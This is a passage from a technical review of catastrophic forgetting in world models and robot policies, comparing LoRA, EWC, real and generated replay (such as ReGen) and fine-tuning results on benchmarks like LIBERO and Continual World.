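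Protecting the actor directly had already worked for model-free agents. In *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2022) trained soft actor-critic agents on Continual World's robot-arm tasks. Imitating past behaviour worked better than the other protective methods they considered, while restricting changes to the critic usually did not help. Their best agent, which also used its old policies to explore each new task, succeeded 87% of the time at the end of training, compared with 80% for PackNet.

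### Why does the actor fail?

The recovery experiment shows that reinforcement learning failed where imitation worked, but not why. Nijjer offers three explanations and has tested none of them.

One explanation is that the critic is too optimistic. In the scoring example, the rollout that reached the goal scored 0.81 and the one that wandered scored 0.82. Dreamer's actor learns from targets that include the same kind of estimate, so it could learn to wander. The critic's high values for old tasks fit this explanation. If it is right, the actor is failing because it learns from inflated value estimates, and "only the actor forgets" is not quite accurate.

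Another possibility is that reinforcement learning makes large, noisy updates that spread through the actor's shared weights. That would explain why one recovery run ruined performance on a second task, while imitation never did.

The third is loss of plasticity. The actors could still learn quickly by imitation, so their weights had not lost the ability to change. But the critic's weights might have, or the problem might arise only with the noisier signal from reinforcement learning.

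A shortage of practice could also contribute, since a shrinking share of imagined rollouts start from old tasks as the buffer fills. It cannot be the whole explanation, because reinforcement learning still failed in the recovery experiment, where every rollout began in SimpleCrossing.

Tharwat and colleagues also found that rehearsing earlier behaviour preserved old skills better than practising every task by reinforcement learning. A module trained on all eight tasks at once succeeded 54.6% of the time, compared with 74.9% for one that learned them in sequence and rehearsed its earlier behaviour. They attribute this gap to the difficulty of learning from rare rewards in eight tasks together. On a second benchmark, where all the training took place in imagination, the scores were 67.3% and 74.8%, with slightly overlapping confidence intervals. These results are a problem for Pan and colleagues'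 key assumption that an agent with a perfect simulator of every past task can simply practise them all.

### Agents with no actor to lose

A planning agent without a trained actor avoids this failure. In Continual Bench, keeping the model accurate was enough to keep most of the agent's skills.

Planning with a world model requires a search before every action. Tharwat and colleagues tested a limited form of this planning in which a frozen policy proposed several actions, the world model predicted their outcomes, and the robot carried out one of the best. This method caused no forgetting, but the success rate rose only from 63.7% to 65.1% because the search could choose only among actions the policy proposed. Training a separate steering module for each task raised the success rate to about 80%.

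Many planners also contain parts that can forget, such as TD-MPC2's learned policy and the value function it uses to evaluate a plan's final state. A planner that replaced the actor in one of Nijjer's failed agents would have the same problem. It could use the intact reward head for goals within its search, but it would have to rely on the critic for anything further away.

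## Do large pretrained world models forget when they are trained on new experience?

Nijjer's world model had 17 million parameters and was trained only on a few small gridworlds. Robotics laboratories now build world models from video generators with billions of parameters, pretrained on a huge variety of scenes before any robot data. In experiments from 2026, these large models also lost most of their earlier robot skills when they were trained only on new data, and a small amount of replay prevented most of the loss. Few of the experiments measured the models' predictions directly.

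### What size and pretraining could change

According to the interference formula, forgetting grows with the error on the new data and with the overlap between old and new gradients. Broad pretraining can reduce the error, and extra capacity can reduce the overlap by letting unrelated inputs rely on different weights.

Shared features, however, increase forgetting because they increase the overlap. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.5 on the new data and an overlap of 0.5, so the product is 0.25. A pretrained model with an error of 0.2 and an overlap of 0.8 would have a product of 0.16, which is lower but still well above zero.

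The way laboratories adapt large models also makes forgetting more likely. The new data is usually narrow, perhaps 50 demonstrations of one task on one robot, and the model trains on it repeatedly. The original data is often unavailable for replay. Broad video pretraining teaches a model how scenes look and move, but the model learns what a particular motor command does from the smaller robot datasets.

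### Adapting a world model to a new robot

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *XEWorld*, directly measured old predictions. They fine-tuned a video-based world model on simulated recordings of three two-armed robots doing 25 manipulation tasks. Then they adapted it to another robot, the Franka Panda, using one demonstration per task, 25 episodes in all. The scenes, objects, lighting and camera stayed the same, so only the robot's body changed.

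The main measure of error was LPIPS, which compares predicted and real frames using the features of an image-recognition network. Adaptation reduced the error on the Franka from 0.167 to 0.117, but the error on the UR5, one of the three original robots, rose by 69%.

The error probably rose from a low starting point. A closely related version of the model had an average error of 0.056 on the original robots, and a 69% increase would bring that to about 0.095, still lower than the adapted model's error on the Franka. The model may therefore have become much worse at predicting the UR5 without becoming useless. The test also provides little evidence about whether the model forgot its broad pretraining, because it learned about the UR5 during the earlier round of fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues suggest using replay or updating fewer parameters as remedies.

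### Freezing the large model

A common way to update fewer parameters is *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA). It freezes each large weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product adds a correction:

$$y = Wx + BAx$$

*WorldWander* (2025) uses LoRA on a 5-billion-parameter video model to preserve what the model learned in pretraining. In *Most of the Way There*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply LoRA to a 33-billion-parameter video generator. They train the LoRA matrices and small layers that feed in the robot's actions, together 0.34% of the model, on about 65 hours of robot video. The resulting model scored best on four of the five tracks of a benchmark that compares predictions with real robot recordings. *Back to the Features* (2025) describes a similar option for a model that predicts image features instead of pixels. Only small action blocks are trained and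 the rest of the model stays frozen, so one base model can serve several tasks.

Removing the additions in these designs restores the original model exactly, but the adapted model can still forget while they are in use. If a weight of 2 gives the right prediction in the kitchen and living-room training adds a correction of −0.5, the model uses 1.5 in both rooms. Restoring the kitchen prediction requires knowing when the robot is in the kitchen and switching the correction off there. Wang and colleagues warn that full fine-tuning can erode earlier knowledge, but their benchmark scores measure how well the model learned about robots, not how much of its other knowledge it kept.

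Fang and colleagues tested using one set of LoRA matrices for a sequence of tasks. Their 5.1-billion-parameter world action model, which predicts both video and actions, learned the four main ten-task suites of LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. The table gives average success rates and, in the last column, the average loss across all later tests.

| Training method | Just after learning (%) | At the end (%) | Average loss (points) |
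|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 94.4 | 12.5 | 80.2 |
| LoRA | 84.4 | 11.1 | 67.0 |
| EWC | 95.0 | 13.3 | 78.6 |
| Matching the old model's outputs on new data | 94.2 | 14.9 | 77.4 |
| Replay of raw generated episodes | 89.1 | 70.4 | 16.5 |
| Replay of screened generated episodes | 94.7 | 92.7 | 2.3 |
| Replay of real episodes | 94.6 | 94.6 | 0.1 |

A model that could do only the last of ten tasks would finish at 10% or less, so the first four methods preserved almost nothing. LoRA lost less on average than full fine-tuning mainly because it had learned less, and it finished slightly lower. The replay methods used 20 episodes per old task.

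Because these are success rates, they reflect losses in both video prediction and the choice of actions. Fang and colleagues could only partly separate the two in their component tests.

*HINT-WAM* (Phuong, Li and Wang, 2026) offers a cleaner separation. Its model has a 5-billion-parameter video network and a 1-billion-parameter action network that reads the video network's output. After the model had learned LIBERO's 40 original tasks, the researchers trained it on 90 new ones with 3,921 demonstrations. For the runs with replay, they stored five demonstrations of each original task.

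| Networks updated | Replay | New tasks (%) | Original tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 15.56 | 96.55 |
| Action network only | No | 78.88 | 37.45 |
| Both | No | 81.24 | 32.85 |
| Action network only | Yes | 76.70 | 91.55 |
| Both | Yes | 77.64 | 92.90 |

In the second row, the video network was frozen and could not have forgotten anything, yet success on the original tasks fell by 59 points. Updating the video network as well lowered success by only another 4.6 points. Nijjer found the same division in a much smaller agent, but that agent's actor failed even with replay, whereas in Phuong and colleagues' experiments, replaying five demonstrations per task restored most of the lost success. Phuong and colleagues also developed a training method in which a copy of the model that is given the demonstration's future guides the action network. It retained 44.05% without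 replay and 95.10% with it, so it reduced forgetting but did not remove the need for stored data.

### ReGen

A large video model can also generate its own rehearsal data. In *World Action Models Enable Continual Imitation Learning with Recurrent Generative Replays*, Govind, Reilly and colleagues (2026) do this with ReGen, which uses Cosmos Policy, a world action model built on a 2-billion-parameter video generator. Given an image and an instruction, Cosmos Policy predicts the next 16 actions, the image that should follow them and how close the task is to completion.

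When a new task arrives, ReGen produces examples of each old task as follows:

1. It pairs the old task's instruction with real images from the new task's demonstrations.
2. After 16 steps, it replaces the real images with the model's own predictions and continues from those.
3. At each step, it stores the current image with the first of the 16 predicted actions.
4. It stops when the completion estimate exceeds 0.99 for three steps in a row and reaches 1 at least once, or when the episode hits a maximum length.

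The model then learns to imitate ten generated episodes per old task alongside the new demonstrations. ReGen keeps only the instructions for old tasks, not recordings of them.

In each of three LIBERO suites, Govind and colleagues trained the model on six tasks together, then on four more one at a time. They measured forgetting, shown in the table, as the average percentage of a task's initial success that the model had lost in later tests.

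| Method | Object suite | Goal suite | Spatial suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 82.6 | 100 | 99.8 |
| LoRA | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| EWC | 87.5 | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| PackNet | 99.7 | 100 | 100 |
| ReGen | 26.1 | 44.9 | 17.6 |
| Replay of simulator episodes | 3.0 | 15.4 | −0.02 |
| Replay of real demonstrations | 4.8 | 7.2 | −0.28 |

ReGen prevented more than half of the forgetting in every suite without reducing success on new tasks. It had an extra advantage in the Spatial suite, because its generated episodes began from object layouts taken from the old tasks. The Goal result is uncertain, since a second table in the paper gives 38.7 instead of 44.9. PackNet's near-total loss is puzzling, because its frozen weights should protect old tasks. Each task's weights may not have been restored for testing.

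On a real robot arm, the model learned to put a carrot in a bowl, a carrot on a plate and an eggplant in a bowl. ReGen reduced forgetting from 96.3% to 60.5%, though each test had only ten trials. It also raised success on newly learned tasks from 50% to 80%, which Govind and colleagues attribute to the variety it adds to a small dataset.

The generated episodes were often wrong. At the first stage in the Goal suite, 83% appeared to succeed in the generated images, but only 42% succeeded when the researchers ran the actions in the simulator. Image quality also declined from one training stage to the next, and forgetting increased as quality declined. Each stage's model had trained on images from the previous stage's model, so this is evidence for the copies-of-copies problem that Sun and colleagues anticipated but did not observe. Fang and colleagues avoid repeated copying by generating each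 task's episodes once, just after the model learns the task, and storing them.

*RIFAR* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reran ReGen with three random seeds and compared it with replaying small stores of real data. Replaying three real demonstrations per task led to less forgetting than ReGen in all three suites, by a wide margin in the Goal suite (15.8% against 46.7%). The paper's own method starts its generated episodes from stored images of the old task, 320 time steps per task, and discards episodes whose actions do not match the images. This raised the share of generated episodes that worked in the simulator from 44.0% to 76.9%, and forgetting fell to between 2% and 8%. Starting from a little real data and screening the generated episodes seems to remove most of ReGen's disadvantage.

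### Losing track within one video

A video model can also "forget" without further training. Suppose a household robot's model generates a long video in which the camera turns away from a mug and back, and the mug has vanished. The model has lost information from its *context*, the recent frames it uses as input. Its weights haven't changed, and a new video that starts with the mug in view may be accurate.

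The generator adapted by Wang and colleagues generates video in chunks of 124 frames. Each new chunk receives the first image and a compressed version of the end of the previous chunk, so an event in the middle of an earlier chunk can drop out of the input. On their benchmark, the world model Cosmos 3, with its weights unchanged, scored 55.03 on the core test for one robot and 28.30 on the long-video test. Some of that gap may come from prediction errors that build up over time, not from missing context.

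ReGen's image quality was lower in episodes of a fixed 200 steps than in episodes of 150 steps, which is a problem of length. Quality also declined from one training stage to the next, partly because the weights had changed. To separate the effects of length and training, a tester can give the same real images to the models from before and after the new training and compare predictions of the same length. More context or a better memory of recent frames could keep the mug in the video, but neither would restore knowledge that training had erased from the weights.

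### What pretrained policies suggest

Evidence that fine-tuning erases pretrained abilities is older and more plentiful for policies than for world models. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, showed that an agent can forget a skill before it reaches the part of the task that needs it. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object around a wall in one episode. It had already learned the last two stages but forgot them while practising the first two, and ordinary fine-tuning did no better than training from scratch. When the agent also kept imitating its pretrained behaviour on the last two stages, it completed all four 80% of the time.

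The same problem occurred at a larger scale in the dungeon game NetHack. A policy trained on 115 billion recorded steps scored about 5,000 points but rarely left the first level. Ordinary fine-tuning made the policy worse, but penalising departures from the pretrained policy raised the score above 10,000.

Wołczyk and colleagues studied agents without world models and cared only about the final task, but the order of experience could harm a world model too. A robot's pretrained model might accurately predict what happens inside a cupboard. If the robot first spends a week learning to open the door, that training could damage those predictions before the robot reaches inside.

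Later work is more encouraging for *vision-language-action models*, which are robot policies built on networks pretrained on images and text. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that these policies forgot much less than small policies trained from scratch, even when replay covered only about 2% of the training data. Without replay, this advantage can nearly disappear. When Govind and colleagues fine-tuned one such policy, π0.5, on the LIBERO Goal tasks in sequence, it lost 88% of its earlier success. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), training on new expert demonstrations cut success on earlier tasks from 90.8% to 16.6%. *RECALL* (2026) reports that a robot trained on new data alone had a 56.4% success rate on tasks it should have retained,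 compared with 95.6% when the old data was included.

A model can score very low on a test and still have the knowledge being tested. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) describes a vision-language model whose score on POPE, a test of yes-or-no questions about images, fell from 88.87% to 0.04% after training on robot data. Guessing would score far higher than 0.04%, so the model had probably stopped giving answers in the expected form. A world model could similarly keep its knowledge of objects while its output layers stop using it. Retraining only those layers on a small amount of old data would help show whether the knowledge remains.

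Reinforcement learning may also cause less forgetting than imitation. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that it caused much less in language models and a robot policy when each learned from its own attempts. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting in vision-language-action models trained on a sequence of tasks when this kind of reinforcement learning was combined with a large pretrained model and LoRA. Removing any of the three brought catastrophic forgetting back.

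That recipe does not carry over directly to a world model. A policy can succeed in several ways, so reinforcement learning can favour a solution close to what the policy already does. But a world model must match what the environment did, however far that is from its current prediction, and it normally learns by supervised training. LoRA, the easiest part of the recipe for a world model to adopt, failed on its own in the sequential tests of world action models. Replay is more likely to carry over because it supplies correct answers for old situations, whether the network predicts actions or images.
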